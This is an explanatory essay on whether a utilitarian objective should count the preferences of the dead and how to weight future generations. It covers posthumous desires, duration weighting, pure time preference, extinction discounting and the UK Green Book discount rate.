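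A different justification is concurrentism, the view that satisfying or frustrating a desire matters only if the person has the desire at the time it is about. Heathwood introduces it with Richard Brandt's example of a six-year-old boy who wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. By then he has lost interest, and it seems harmless not to take him. Concurrentism explains why, and it also excludes the dead, because Ruth wants nothing now. Some present desires are excluded too. If someone who recently became a baseball fan wants her team to have won in 2018, her desire doesn't count because she didn't have it in 2018, so the view isn't biased against past desires as such.

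The remaining option is to count some past preferences and not others. Parfit pointed out that many desires are conditional on their own persistence. I may want to go for a walk tomorrow only if I still feel like it then, in which case staying home after I've lost interest doesn't frustrate my desire. Wishes about what happens after death aren't conditional in this way, since nobody wants to be cremated only if they still want it when the time comes.

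But people also abandon desires that weren't conditional. Asker (2024), in *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires*, cites a suggestion by Parfit and Krister Bykvist that this is common with ideals. A Buddhist may want to remain one in old age even if she no longer wants to by then. She may later convert to Christianity. Bykvist argued in 2003 that preference utilitarians can deal with abandoned preferences without excluding any of them just because they are past. In *Comments on Dennis McKerlie's ‘Rational Choice, Changes in Values over Time’* (2007), he concedes some of the difficulties that McKerlie raised for this theory.

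David Boonin, whom Asker discusses, would accept that frustrating an abandoned but unconditional desire makes a person's life as a whole go worse, but deny that it does so for the rest of their life. This distinction may explain why the harm is easy to overlook. It doesn't resolve the house case, though, because a utilitarian who adds up whole lives must still count the sister's old preference.

Asker prefers a rule associated with Luper, which ignores desires that people gave up by changing their minds but keeps those they lost involuntarily, for instance by dying. Under this rule, Ruth's wish for her orchard counts, but the sister's old opposition and the boy's wish about the roller coaster don't. In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper argues similarly that Parfit can be indifferent to desires we no longer care about without being indifferent to what happens after we die.

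Heathwood objects that if the boy had lost his desire because of a blow to the head, we could still ignore it on his fiftieth birthday. Perhaps that is because he would have outgrown it anyway. But Ruth might also have changed her mind about the orchard if she had lived to see what her family needed. The older a wish is, and the more the world has changed since, the harder it is to know whether the person would have kept it.

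We might instead give all past preferences a reduced weight. Rønnow-Rasmussen objects that nobody has explained what justifies the reduction. A rule that counts past preferences only when they don't conflict with present ones also violates G. E. Moore's principle that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its own nature.

One possible explanation is that we care less about what is already past. Parfit imagined a patient who either had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour tomorrow. The patient should apparently hope for the ten hours yesterday. If frustrating Ruth's preferences harms her in the past, we might discount that harm in the same way. Heathwood replies that other people may have no reason to share the patient's attitude, and that the attitude may be rational only towards harms we feel.

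### Whether the dead would outvote the living

Demographers' estimates imply that roughly 100 billion people have died, compared with about eight billion alive now. Suppose all the living want women to vote, a tenth of the dead wanted only men to vote, and the other dead had no opinion. If all these preferences are equally strong and have equal weight, the dead outweigh the living by ten billion to eight billion.

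This is close to an objection by the economist Tyler Cowen, whom Hanson also quotes. Cowen thinks the dead shouldn't count in social welfare, and asks how many of them would prefer undemocratic or racist outcomes. Hanson relies on other people's offence to keep racists from getting their way. In the example, this works only if the living care more than 1.25 times as strongly as the dead, and a normalisation rule may not allow a difference that large.

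Cowen's objection depends on what the dead wanted, not on their being dead, since some living people want racist outcomes too. If we exclude such preferences whoever holds them, we still have to decide what to do about Ruth's orchard. If we count them when the living hold them, it is unclear why we should stop counting them when the holder dies.

The choice of scale greatly affects how much influence the dead have. The conceivable histories include some in which Ruth starves as a child, so on a scale that covers all of them, keeping the orchard might raise her utility only from 0.88 to 0.90. Ruth's life is the same in every history still open to Mara, so if only those histories set the scale, the same choice might raise her utility from 0 to 1. Every dead person who had any preference about the matter would then have as large a stake as a living person whose whole future depended on it. Anyone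 who wants to count the dead without letting them dominate therefore has a reason to use the wider scale.

Small frustrations can also add up over a long time. Kultgen (2022), in *Posthumous Repugnancy*, imagines Rosa, who dies contented at a hundred. Her one remaining wish, a weak one, is that people will say only good things about her. Her neighbours start a cult devoted to speaking ill of her, and it lasts for thousands of years. If her life had a utility of 100 and each day's slander subtracts 0.001, then after about 274 years her life will no longer count as having been worth living. Kultgen argues that this is so implausible that we should deny that events after death can harm anyone.

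The case is less damaging if we use Rosa's own ranking of whole histories. She would surely have preferred her life followed by endless slander to never having lived, so that life has the higher utility however long the cult lasts. The total can fall without limit only if we count each insult as a separate loss of the same size, and someone with a weak wish about her reputation probably wouldn't rank histories that way.

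### How long the wish lasted

Some of the dead held their wishes for decades and others for a few days. Bostrom, in *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, argues that a desire should count for more the longer someone holds it. In his main example, Alice and Bob each live for two hours, and you will paint a wall long after both are dead. Alice wants it yellow her whole life. Bob spends his first hour wanting it blue and his second wanting it green. Their desires are alike in every other way, and nobody else has a desire about the color.

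If duration didn't matter, the three colours would tie, because each satisfies one desire. Bostrom thinks yellow is better because it satisfies Alice completely, whereas blue or green satisfies Bob only half the time. Treating the three colours as equally good would give Bob more weight than Alice merely because he changes his mind more often. If his favourite colour drifted smoothly from blue to green, he would have infinitely many desires, which could outweigh those of a thousand people like Alice.

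Bostrom therefore divides each life into one-minute segments and gives every segment equal weight. This makes a desire's weight proportional to how long someone holds it.

| People | Yellow | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Alice and two people like Bob | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Alice and three people like Bob | 120 | 180 | 180 |

A person who lived for only one minute would have 1/120 of Alice's weight. Bostrom denies that this is unfair. Long-lived people also eat more bread over their lives, because they are alive on more days and not because they deserve more. The rule would reduce the voting power of the dead if they had shorter lives than people alive now will. If their lives were half as long on average, for example, their advantage in numbers of about twelve to one would give them an advantage in voting power of only about six to one.

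Only subjective time counts, meaning time during which the person has experiences. Otherwise, someone who wanted to be king could acquire a claim to the throne by sleeping dreamlessly for thousands of years. Ruth's wish therefore gains no weight after her death, and the wishes of people frozen by cryonics gain none while they are frozen. Bostrom also leans towards counting a desire only while the person is conscious of it. Ruth's wish would then be weighted by the hours she spent thinking about her orchard rather than the decades she owned it.

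Bostrom tests the rule on Simbad, a sailor who always wanted a burial at sea but decided in his last week that he would rather be buried beside his wife. The rule seems to imply that he should be buried at sea. Bostrom replies that a later wish is often better informed, and that both wishes may have come from a deeper one for a fitting end to his life. There are also practical reasons to let people change their minds. If none of this applies, Bostrom accepts that someone who aims only to satisfy desires should bury Simbad at sea. Luper's rule implies that Simbad should be buried beside his wife, because he abandoned his earlier wish. This conclusion seems more plausible.

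The duration rule also affects how we compare extending a life with creating a new one. People usually want their own future to go well, so satisfying someone's later desires also satisfies their earlier desires about that future. Bostrom concludes that giving an existing person ten more years is better than creating a new person who lives ten equally good years. This is a reason against replacing people, though creating enough new people could still outweigh it.

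### Past selves

We face a similar problem within a single life whenever our values change. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a group made up of their selves at different times, and judges each outcome by a weighted average of those selves' utilities:

U = Σ αᵢ uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the utility function of the self at time i, and αᵢ is that self's weight. The weights add up to 1. Brandt thought that every past self should have a weight of 0. Pettigrew rejects this, but he also denies that rationality requires equal weights, since equal weights could alienate people from their own decisions. He suggests giving more weight to selves we are more closely connected to, through shared memories and beliefs, shared values, or sacrifices by one self that benefit another. He doesn't derive exact weights from these connections.

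His argument for counting past selves starts with an example about a dead relative. Roshni's grandmother gave up painting and country walks to teach her, and hoped she would go to university. Roshni now leans slightly against going. Suppose her utilities are 0.48 for going and 0.52 for not going, while her grandmother's are 1 and 0. A weight of 4% for her grandmother is then enough to change the decision, and it seems reasonable for Roshni to let that happen.

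Pettigrew goes further and argues that Roshni may be obliged to give her grandmother's preferences some weight, because Roshni benefited from her grandmother's sacrifices. The larger the sacrifice, the larger the minimum weight. The benefit must be just, and the obligation is weaker if the person who benefits didn't ask for it. An act done in the hope of repayment doesn't count as a sacrifice. If the grandmother taught Roshni to get her to university rather than to give her the choice, Roshni has no obligation under this argument.

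Blandine's case is meant to be parallel. She spent years studying and practising instruments to become a musician, and missed time with friends as a result. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music. She now wants to study physics, and her earlier work has earned her a place to do so. Pettigrew thinks she should give some weight to the preferences of the past selves who made this possible.

The cases differ because Roshni's grandmother still held her values when she died, whereas Blandine gave hers up. Pettigrew replies that Blandine's earlier selves never changed their minds, but ceased to exist with their values intact, as the grandmother did. If we accept this, we must give up Luper's distinction and once again count the sister's old opposition to selling the house. It seems safer to say that the parallel fails here. Roshni's case is still a reason to count the preferences of the dead,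 but it doesn't show that people must keep pursuing ambitions they have dropped.

The parallel with a utilitarian objective is also limited because Pettigrew's weights depend on who is choosing. Roshni has a debt to her grandmother that a stranger doesn't have. In an aggregate objective, each person's weight stays the same no matter who acts on the objective, so it can't reflect such debts unless it includes the preferences of people who think they matter.

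### Leaving out the dead but not future people

Ignoring Ruth simply because she doesn't exist would also mean ignoring Leo, who will be born next year. Heathwood discusses a company that dumps toxic waste near the house where a boy, Jules, will be born two years later. The dumping can harm Jules because he will exist when he suffers its effects. If harm requires only that the victim exist when the harm occurs, we can protect Leo while denying that anything happening now is bad for Ruth now. This doesn't answer those who say that selling the orchard harms Ruth during her lifetime.

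Our choices can still affect what Leo experiences, but if experience is what matters, we must also ignore the living man whose friends betray him in secret.

Another suggestion is that utilitarian concern for others extends our concern for ourselves, which is mostly about the future. Rønnow-Rasmussen takes this idea from Wlodek Rabinowicz, who also noticed its weakness. We could just as well identify with someone in the past. If I imagine being Ruth at sixty, the fate of her orchard lies in my future.

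Bostrom objects to any rule that counts only present and future desires. According to special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two distant events came first, so you could escape some of your obligations by travelling in a fast enough spaceship. The rule can be repaired by ignoring only people who died early enough for light from their deaths to have reached us by now, because all observers agree on the order of two events if light from one could reach the other. On Earth, this would exclude nearly everyone we would call dead.

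Concurrentism separates the dead from future people without referring to dates, because Leo will want things while they are happening and Ruth no longer does. It also avoids the time inconsistency that dropping the dead caused in the case of Ann and Ben's meadow. If both die before the farming would begin, concurrentism treats the two plans as equally good for them and favours farming from the start, because Fay and Gus will want it. But it gives no weight to what Ann and Ben want for the meadow after their deaths, even while they are alive.

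## Weighting future people by date and by chance of existing

Concurrentism counts Leo in full, along with people born in five hundred years, if there are any. Economists who advise governments nevertheless give very little weight to benefits that far off, for three reasons that are easy to confuse:

- Future people live later than we do.
- They may never exist, because humanity may die out first.
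- They may be richer than we are, so that extra goods would do less for them.

Future benefits might be discounted because of their date, because future people will be richer, or because humanity might go extinct, but only the date would be a reason to give the people themselves less weight. If Leo's grandchildren are twice as rich as we are, an extra £100 will raise their utility by less than it would raise ours, but their utility functions already reflect that. A risk of extinction makes it less likely that there will be anyone to benefit, but whoever does exist can still count in full.

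Economists usually combine date and wealth in a formula that goes back to the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = r + ηg

Here r is the rate of pure time preference, which gives people less weight simply because they live later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If g is 2% a year, people will be twice as rich in 35 years, and if η is 1, an extra pound will be worth half as much to them as to us. As Chichilnisky and colleagues point out, climate change could instead make later generations poorer than we are. An extra pound would then be worth more to them than to us.

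Pure time preference on its own gives a person who lives t years from now a weight of

w(t) = exp(−rt)

| r, per year | Weight 100 years from now | Weight 500 years from now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0.5% | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| 1.5% | 0.22 | 0.0006 |

If r is 1% a year, one death today counts as much as 148 deaths five hundred years from now. The choice of r was a large part of a dispute between the economists William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern about how fast to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Nordhaus used 1.5%, and Stern used 0.1%, only to allow for the risk of extinction.

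### The case against pure time preference

Sidgwick thought that the time at which someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness "from a universal point of view". Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weak imagination, although he did it himself later in the same paper. Nordhaus suggested that Stern's position came from the British utilitarian tradition, but John Rawls, one of utilitarianism's best-known critics, also rejected pure time preference.

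One argument against weighting people by date compares two lives that are identical except for their dates. Neither person is needier or more deserving, and it is hard to see why the date alone would make one matter less.

People are often impatient about their own pleasures, and a preference utilitarian has some reason to respect that. *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (Tyler Cowen, Marginal Revolution, 2019) argues that this reason doesn't apply between generations. If Mara would rather have a holiday this year than next, she is choosing between two holidays of her own. Nobody's life contains both our pleasures and those of people in 2500, so no one can be impatient between them in that way. Mara might also want present people to do better than later ones, but the objective already counts that wish among her preferences, and the wish doesn't justify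 lowering anyone else's weight.

### Special obligations to people near us

Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends giving priority to people who are closer in time. In Lloyd's example, someone who will never leave a military bunker can deactivate only one of two missiles. The smaller will kill 5,000 people five days from now, and the larger will kill 6,000 people seventy years from now. Many of the people Lloyd asked would stop the smaller one. Any rate of pure time preference above about 0.26% a year also favours stopping the smaller one.

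Survey evidence is mixed. When Shane Frederick asked people in 2003 to compare a death next year with a death in a hundred years, 64% called them equally bad. But the median respondent thought a programme would have to save 324 lives a hundred years from now to be as good as one that saved 100 this year, which implies an annual discount rate of about 1.2%. Frederick suspected that some people doubted whether the later lives would really be saved, which is a reason based on chance rather than date.

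Lloyd's claim is about duties, and he points out that two deaths can be equally bad even if we have a stronger duty to prevent the earlier one. That makes his view easier to reconcile with the survey, but less useful here. An aggregate objective ranks histories by how good they are, so a duty that doesn't depend on which history is better gives us no reason to change the weights.

In *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, Mogensen (2022) examines the idea that we may care more about nearer generations because they are more closely related to us. The next generation are our children, nephews and nieces, and each later generation is more distantly related. Parfit had raised two objections to this idea, and he and Cowen repeated them in a 1992 paper.

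One was that family ties make no difference when we inflict grave harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe, because diverting a runaway trolley from five people towards one seems much harder to justify if the one is your own child.

Parfit's other objection was that kinship can't justify a constant discount rate. Kinship adds to the concern we owe everybody, so even our most distant descendants should count for at least as much as strangers do now. At 1.5% a year, compounded annually, people living five hundred years from now have a weight of 1/1,710. To justify that by kinship, we would have to value a benefit to one of us more than the same benefit to 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen considers this excessive and suggests that the weight should never fall below 1/500.

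Someone in Britain with no relatives in Bangladesh also has no reason of kinship to help Bangladeshis today rather than Bangladeshis in a century, since both are strangers. Mogensen answers that some decisions, such as those on climate change, belong to all living people together. Suppose Hiroko and Nadezhda can jointly save two of three drowning people: Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger. Together they have most reason to save the two children, although neither mother has any reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger. Humanity as a whole might similarly have reason to favour the next generation, since all of its members are children of people alive today.

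Mogensen concludes that kinship justifies some discounting. But the discounting depends on who is alive now, because the next generation will have closer relatives of its own to favour. Mogensen sees no problem with society's preferences changing when its members do, but this is a problem for a planner who follows one objective throughout, because it brings back the time inconsistency of the decision-time rule.

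### Excessive sacrifice

Economists also defend discounting as a way to protect people alive today from having to save too much. Without discounting, if a pound saved today produces even a tiny benefit every year for ever, the total benefit eventually exceeds what we gave up, so we should keep saving until we have almost nothing left. Kenneth Arrow calculated that without pure time preference we might have to save at least two thirds of our income, which he called "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation".

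Weighting people by kinship doesn't help much with this. Even at Mogensen's minimum weight of 1/500, a hundred billion future people count for as much as 200 million living ones.

The objection is about how much anyone can be asked to give up, and we could meet it by limiting sacrifices. Discounting goes further, because it also lowers the weight of later people when helping them requires no sacrifice from us. In the bunker, for example, the person gives up no more by stopping one missile than by stopping the other. A utilitarian may not want a limit on sacrifices either, but the objection is then the general one that utilitarianism demands too much, and it applies equally to helping poor people alive today.

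### Endless futures

A more technical argument is that equal weights don't work if there will always be another generation. Suppose every generation has a utility of 1. The total is infinite, and raising the tenth generation's utility to 2 leaves it infinite, so the total doesn't reflect the improvement. With any positive r, both totals are finite and the second is higher.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans showed in 1960 that the problem also arises for rankings that don't add up utilities. Under fairly weak conditions, a ranking of endless futures must show some impatience if it reflects every improvement and is continuous (roughly, tiny changes in utility never cause a sudden jump in the ranking). Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no continuous ranking can reflect every improvement and also treat generations equally, meaning that swapping the utilities of any two makes no difference.

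Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2021), in *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto*, review the work of later economists who gave up continuity and asked only for a numerical score that treats generations equally. Whether such a score exists depends on which changes must raise it when nobody loses.

| Change that must raise the score | Is there such a score? |
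|---|---|
| At least one generation gains | no, even with only two possible utility levels |
| Infinitely many generations gain | no, even with only two possible utility levels |
| A positive share of all generations gains | only if there are finitely many utility levels |
| Every generation gains | yes if utilities are 0, 1, 2 and so on, but no if they can be any number from 0 to 1 |

If utilities are whole numbers, the score can be the utility of the worst-off generation. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that we can rank all endless futures, count every improvement and treat generations equally if we don't require a score. But William Zame and Luc Lauwers later showed that nobody can write down an explicit rule for such a ranking, so a planner couldn't use it.

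These theorems are a serious problem for equal weights, but they don't show that later people matter less, and they don't support any particular discount rate. Chichilnisky and colleagues also doubt that Koopmans meant his result to apply to generations, because he presented it as a study of a single consumer. They report that Diamond has since argued against using such results to decide whether to discount future generations' welfare.

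### Weighting generations by their chance of existing

The theorems assume that the future has no end. Chichilnisky and colleagues, one of whom is Peter Hammond, assume instead that humanity will die out at some unknown date. They show that equal weights then give a finite total, provided that the expected number of people is finite and that each person's utility has an upper and a lower limit. The argument has three steps:

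1. Let πₜ be the probability that humanity survives until generation t. Someone in that generation has utility u if they exist and 0 if they don't, so their expected utility is πₜu.
2. Adding up everyone's expected utility gives Σ πₜUₜ, where Uₜ is the total utility generation t will have if it exists.
3. If nobody's utility can be further than B from zero and the expected number of people is N, the sum lies between −BN and BN. It also doesn't depend on the order in which we add the terms.

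The formula, called extinction discounting, looks like ordinary discounting with πₜ in place of exp(−rt). But πₜ appears because we are maximising an expected total in which everyone who exists has a weight of 1, not because anyone chose it as a weight. Larger generations also count for more, so if the population grows faster than the chance of survival falls, later generations will have more influence on the total than we do.

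Suppose the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year and 100 million people are born every year until it happens. The expected number of future births is then about 100 billion. If births instead grew by 1% a year for ever, the expected number would be infinite. It can be infinite even if humanity is certain to die out eventually. For example, if the chance of surviving to century n were 1/n and the population stayed constant, the expected number would be proportional to 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, which grows without bound. The limit on utility matters for a similar reason. If the chance of survival halved with each generation but utility doubled, every generation would add the same amount to the sum, which would then be infinite.

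Once we have allowed for the risk of extinction in this way, discounting again for uncertainty counts that risk twice. Suppose 100 people are alive now, and there is an 80% chance that a second generation of 100 will follow. Policy X gives each living person 5 extra units of utility, while Policy Y gives each member of the second generation 7.

| | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if the second generation exists (80%) | 500 | 700 |
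| Gain if it doesn't (20%) | 500 | 0 |
| Expected gain | 500 | 560 |
| Expected gain with a further discount of 0.8 | 500 | 448 |

Policy Y is better, but the further discount makes X look better. That discount has the same effect as believing that the second generation's chance of existing is only 64%.

A planner who discounts for extinction by a constant factor of 0.8 can also overlook the value of preventing it. If each member of the second generation would have a utility of 50, raising their chance of existing from 80% to 90% adds 500 to the expected total, as much as policy X.

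Weighting by chance also differs from giving contingent people a fraction of full weight. If having a child now were certain to produce Clara, her chance of existing under that option would be 1, and she would count in full.

### Applying the formula to the past

If weight falls with date, people who lived before us get more weight than we do. Someone who lived 100 years ago has t = −100, so at 1% a year the formula gives them a weight of exp(1), or about 2.7. The weight rises to 148 for someone who lived 500 years ago and to about 485 million for someone who lived 2,000 years ago. This rarely matters on the welfare reading, but on the preference reading, one ancient Roman with a wish about our century could outweigh the population of the European Union.

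We could avoid this by measuring distance from the present in both directions:

w(t) = exp(−r|t|)

Someone who lived a hundred years ago then has a weight of 0.37, the same as someone who will live a hundred years from now. But this version is time inconsistent. Suppose Ruth lived fifty years ago and her descendant Ivy will live fifty years from now. Keeping the orchard for ever is worth 3 to Ruth, and selling it in fifty years is worth 2 to Ivy.

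| Formula and date of evaluation | Keep (Ruth) | Sell (Ivy) |
|---|---|---|
| exp(−rt), today | 4.95 | 1.21 |
| exp(−rt), in fifty years | 8.15 | 2.00 |
| exp(−r\|t\|), today | 1.82 | 1.21 |
| exp(−r\|t\|), in fifty years | 1.10 | 2.00 |

The original formula always favours Ruth by about four to one, because moving the present forward multiplies both weights by the same amount. The symmetric formula favours keeping the orchard when applied today, but favours selling it when the time comes. So pure time preference either gives the distant dead enormous weight or makes us abandon our plans. Extinction discounting does neither, because it weights people by their probability of existing, which is 1 for the dead and cannot be higher for anyone.

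#### Planners who count past selves

The same conflict can arise within one life. *Backward Discounting* (Ray, Vellodi and Wang, 2017) studies people who discount their past as well as their future. At thirty, someone who discounts at 2% a year in both directions gives present pleasures a weight of 1 and pleasures at seventy a weight of 0.45. At seventy, the same person reverses those weights and regrets having spent so much when young.

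The seventy-year-old can't go back and save more, so people's choices reflect only the younger self's weights. The economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy argue in *The social discount rate* (2004) that policymakers should therefore be more patient than private citizens. A planner who counts both selves equally gives each age a weight of 1 + 0.45, and so doesn't discount consumption at seventy. If the older self gets only a quarter of the planner's concern, consumption at seventy counts for 0.68 as much as consumption at thirty, well above the younger self's 0.45.

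To stick to such a plan, the planner must keep counting selves who no longer exist. Suppose a planner counts a person's selves at thirty, fifty and seventy equally but drops the youngest when the person reaches fifty. The planner will then value consumption at seventy about 10% more, relative to consumption at fifty, than the original plan did. In a passage quoted by Caliendo, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer made the related complaint that planners who enforce a person's first plan are guarding "nonexistent former selves". A preference utilitarian who already counts Ruth has little reason to object to counting former selves.

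Caplin and Leahy's argument also weakens the case for basing weights on market interest rates. Those rates reflect the choices of people trading now, and neither their older selves nor later generations can take part.

### Official discount rates

British officials use a Treasury manual called the Green Book to assess public projects. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets pure time preference at 0.5% a year and cites research that puts the plausible range at 0 to 1%. Adding 2% for growth and 1% for "catastrophic risk" gives a headline rate of 3.5%.

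In a review that the Treasury commissioned, Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommended 3% instead, made up as follows:

| Component | Earlier rate | Recommended rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Growth in consumption | 1 × 2% = 2% | 1.25 × 1.5% = 1.875% |
| Rare economic disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Adjustment after comparison with bond yields and other evidence | none | 0.125% |
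| Risk | 1% | 1% |
| Total | 3.5% | 3% |

The government has since lowered the headline rate to 3%, according to the University of York (2026). In Freeman and Groom's breakdown, only 0.5 percentage points of that rate are a weight on people. That part alone gives someone living a hundred years from now a weight of 0.61.

The old risk term probably led to double counting. Freeman and Groom say it combined the risks of human extinction, individual death and project obsolescence without specifying how much it allowed for each. An official who had already reduced a project's expected benefits because it might become obsolete would then have discounted them again for the same reason. They would account for obsolescence when estimating benefits, and keep the 1% in the discount rate for projects whose benefits tend to be largest when the economy is doing well.

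Their case for keeping pure time preference at 0.5% is modest. They say good evidence on society's preferences is scarce, and they rely partly on expert opinion. The research centre CETEx had recommended zero. HM Treasury describes the parameter as "impatience", which suggests a person's attitude to their own future, so the description doesn't answer Sidgwick's objection to weighting people by when they live.

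Officials have also had to test very long-term projects with pure time preference set to zero. Freeman and Groom would drop this test because they think the Treasury should give its single best view of social welfare. They would instead show the undiscounted benefits for each period, so that people can discuss fairness between generations separately. They would also assess effects more than 125 years away without a standard discount rate.

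Dong-Xuan and Bich (2024), in *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting*, instead use several discount rates. Their planner calculates a project's value at each rate, adds a larger bonus the less plausible the rate is, and judges the project by the lowest result. Suppose a project has a value of 0.04 at a low rate and −0.06 at a high one. If both rates are fully plausible, neither gets a bonus, and the planner rejects the project. If the high rate is implausible enough to get a bonus of 0.1, its result rises to 0.04 and the planner accepts the project. The planner doesn't have to choose a single rate, but must still decide how plausible each one is.
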